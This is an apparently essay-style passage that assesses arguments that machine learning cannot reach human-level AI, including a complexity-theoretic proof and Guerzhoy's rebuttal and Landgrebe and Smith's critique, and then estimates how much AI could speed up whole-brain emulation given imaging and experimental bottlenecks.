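They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. For each situation, B_s is the set of human-like behaviors, and B is the set of all possible behaviors. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

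Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here Pr is the probability for a randomly chosen situation, n is the length of the situation's description, and |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. The program only needs to beat chance by the margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some power of 1/n. Ingenia's method needs to find such a program only some of the time.

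The proof compares this task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each a string with a label of 0 or 1. They are guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. They must determine which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, on the standard assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.

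The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose a fast method, M, can do Ingenia's task.
2. Give M the examples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, as if each x were a situation and each y a person's behavior.
3. Run M several times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the best one. With 100,000 new examples, luck would rarely move a score more than half a percentage point from 50%, so even a small real advantage would show.
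4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M can't exist, and that any AI built in the near future will be a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it carefully.

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that M only had to work on human behavior, but the proof gives it examples from any source. Human behavior has a lot of structure. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random strings of letters. A method could use this structure to learn human behavior quickly but fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in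 which case there would be no contradiction.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. Every step still applies if we replace "human behavior" with "labels for the photographs in the ImageNet collection", yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same steps would even "prove" that no program can learn to separate bright images from dark ones.

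This objection is convincing. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists already knew. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behavior precisely in mathematical terms and prove that this particular pattern is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is easy to learn.

Even a repaired proof might not rule out human-level AI. Ingenia's program has to do what people do, but a machine can match or exceed a human ability by doing something else. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted only about half of professionals' moves, yet the program played far better than they did.

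Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give another argument that AI can't match the brain's abilities. They accept that the brain is entirely physical, but think mathematics can't adequately model such a complex system or the changing world in which it acts. A program learns from past examples, so good results in training don't guarantee that it will perform well if the world later behaves differently.

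They illustrate the problem with a bet that multiplies a person's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. On average, money grows by 5% a round. But someone who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, and nearly everyone who keeps playing eventually loses almost everything. The average across many people is a poor guide to what will happen to one person over time.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that learning from the past doesn't guarantee success in a changing world. But people also learn from the past and cope without that guarantee, and an AI would only have to do about as well. The claim that nobody can model a whole brain is a reason to doubt emulation, but it is a reason to doubt other kinds of AI only if they also need such a model.

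They also distrust benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting results on one popular programming test in 2026, after it examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the answers from memory. These are good reasons to discount scores on old public tests, but memorization doesn't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no earlier proof to memorize.

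### Would such AI speed up work on the brain?

If engineers can build human-level AI without first reverse-engineering the brain, they could use it to study the brain. How much it would help with a task depends on whether the task needs only thinking and computing or also involves physical work that takes time.

AI can greatly speed up analysis. It already does most of the work of tracing neurons, and it can write simulation code, fit models to recordings and suggest which experiment would best separate two theories. But someone still has to run the experiments, and if AI suggests ten times as many while a laboratory can still run only a few at a time, most of the new ideas will have to wait.

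Many steps in brain research can't be sped up, even by using more mice. A mouse takes about two months to reach adulthood, and testing whether it remembers something for a month takes a month.

Imaging can be split among microscopes working in parallel, but a human brain would require a very large number of them. Researchers using LICONN, a tissue-swelling method like E11 Bio's, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years for a human brain. Some microscopes already capture data 56 times as fast, though not yet in enough detail. If they could capture enough detail at that speed, 16,000 of them could image a human brain in a year, and 64,000 could do it in three months. AI might design better microscopes, but factories would still have to build them.

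Chemically preparing a whole brain would take several more weeks. Imaging also destroys the tissue, so a team that later realized it hadn't measured an important receptor would need another brain. It would probably practice on mice first. Two two-month rounds on mouse brains, six weeks of preparation and a three-month scan add up to more than eight months, even if everything works and AI does all the analysis instantly. The team would also need to know how synapses change as a person learns, which may require many slow experiments on living neurons.

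AI could therefore cut decades of work to a few years, or perhaps less, but it probably couldn't produce a faithful human emulation overnight. Without AI's help, Schons expects one in the late 2040s at the earliest. Given how quickly AI improved in 2026, human-level AI will probably come before emulation, contrary to the view that AI must wait for neuroscience.

An emulation would also be an expensive way to get a capable machine. A human brain model would need an estimated 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, enough to fill 12,500 to 37,500 H100 chips, to run one mind at about the speed of the original. People might still want an emulation to study the brain or preserve a particular person, because a machine that only has the same abilities could not replace it for those purposes.
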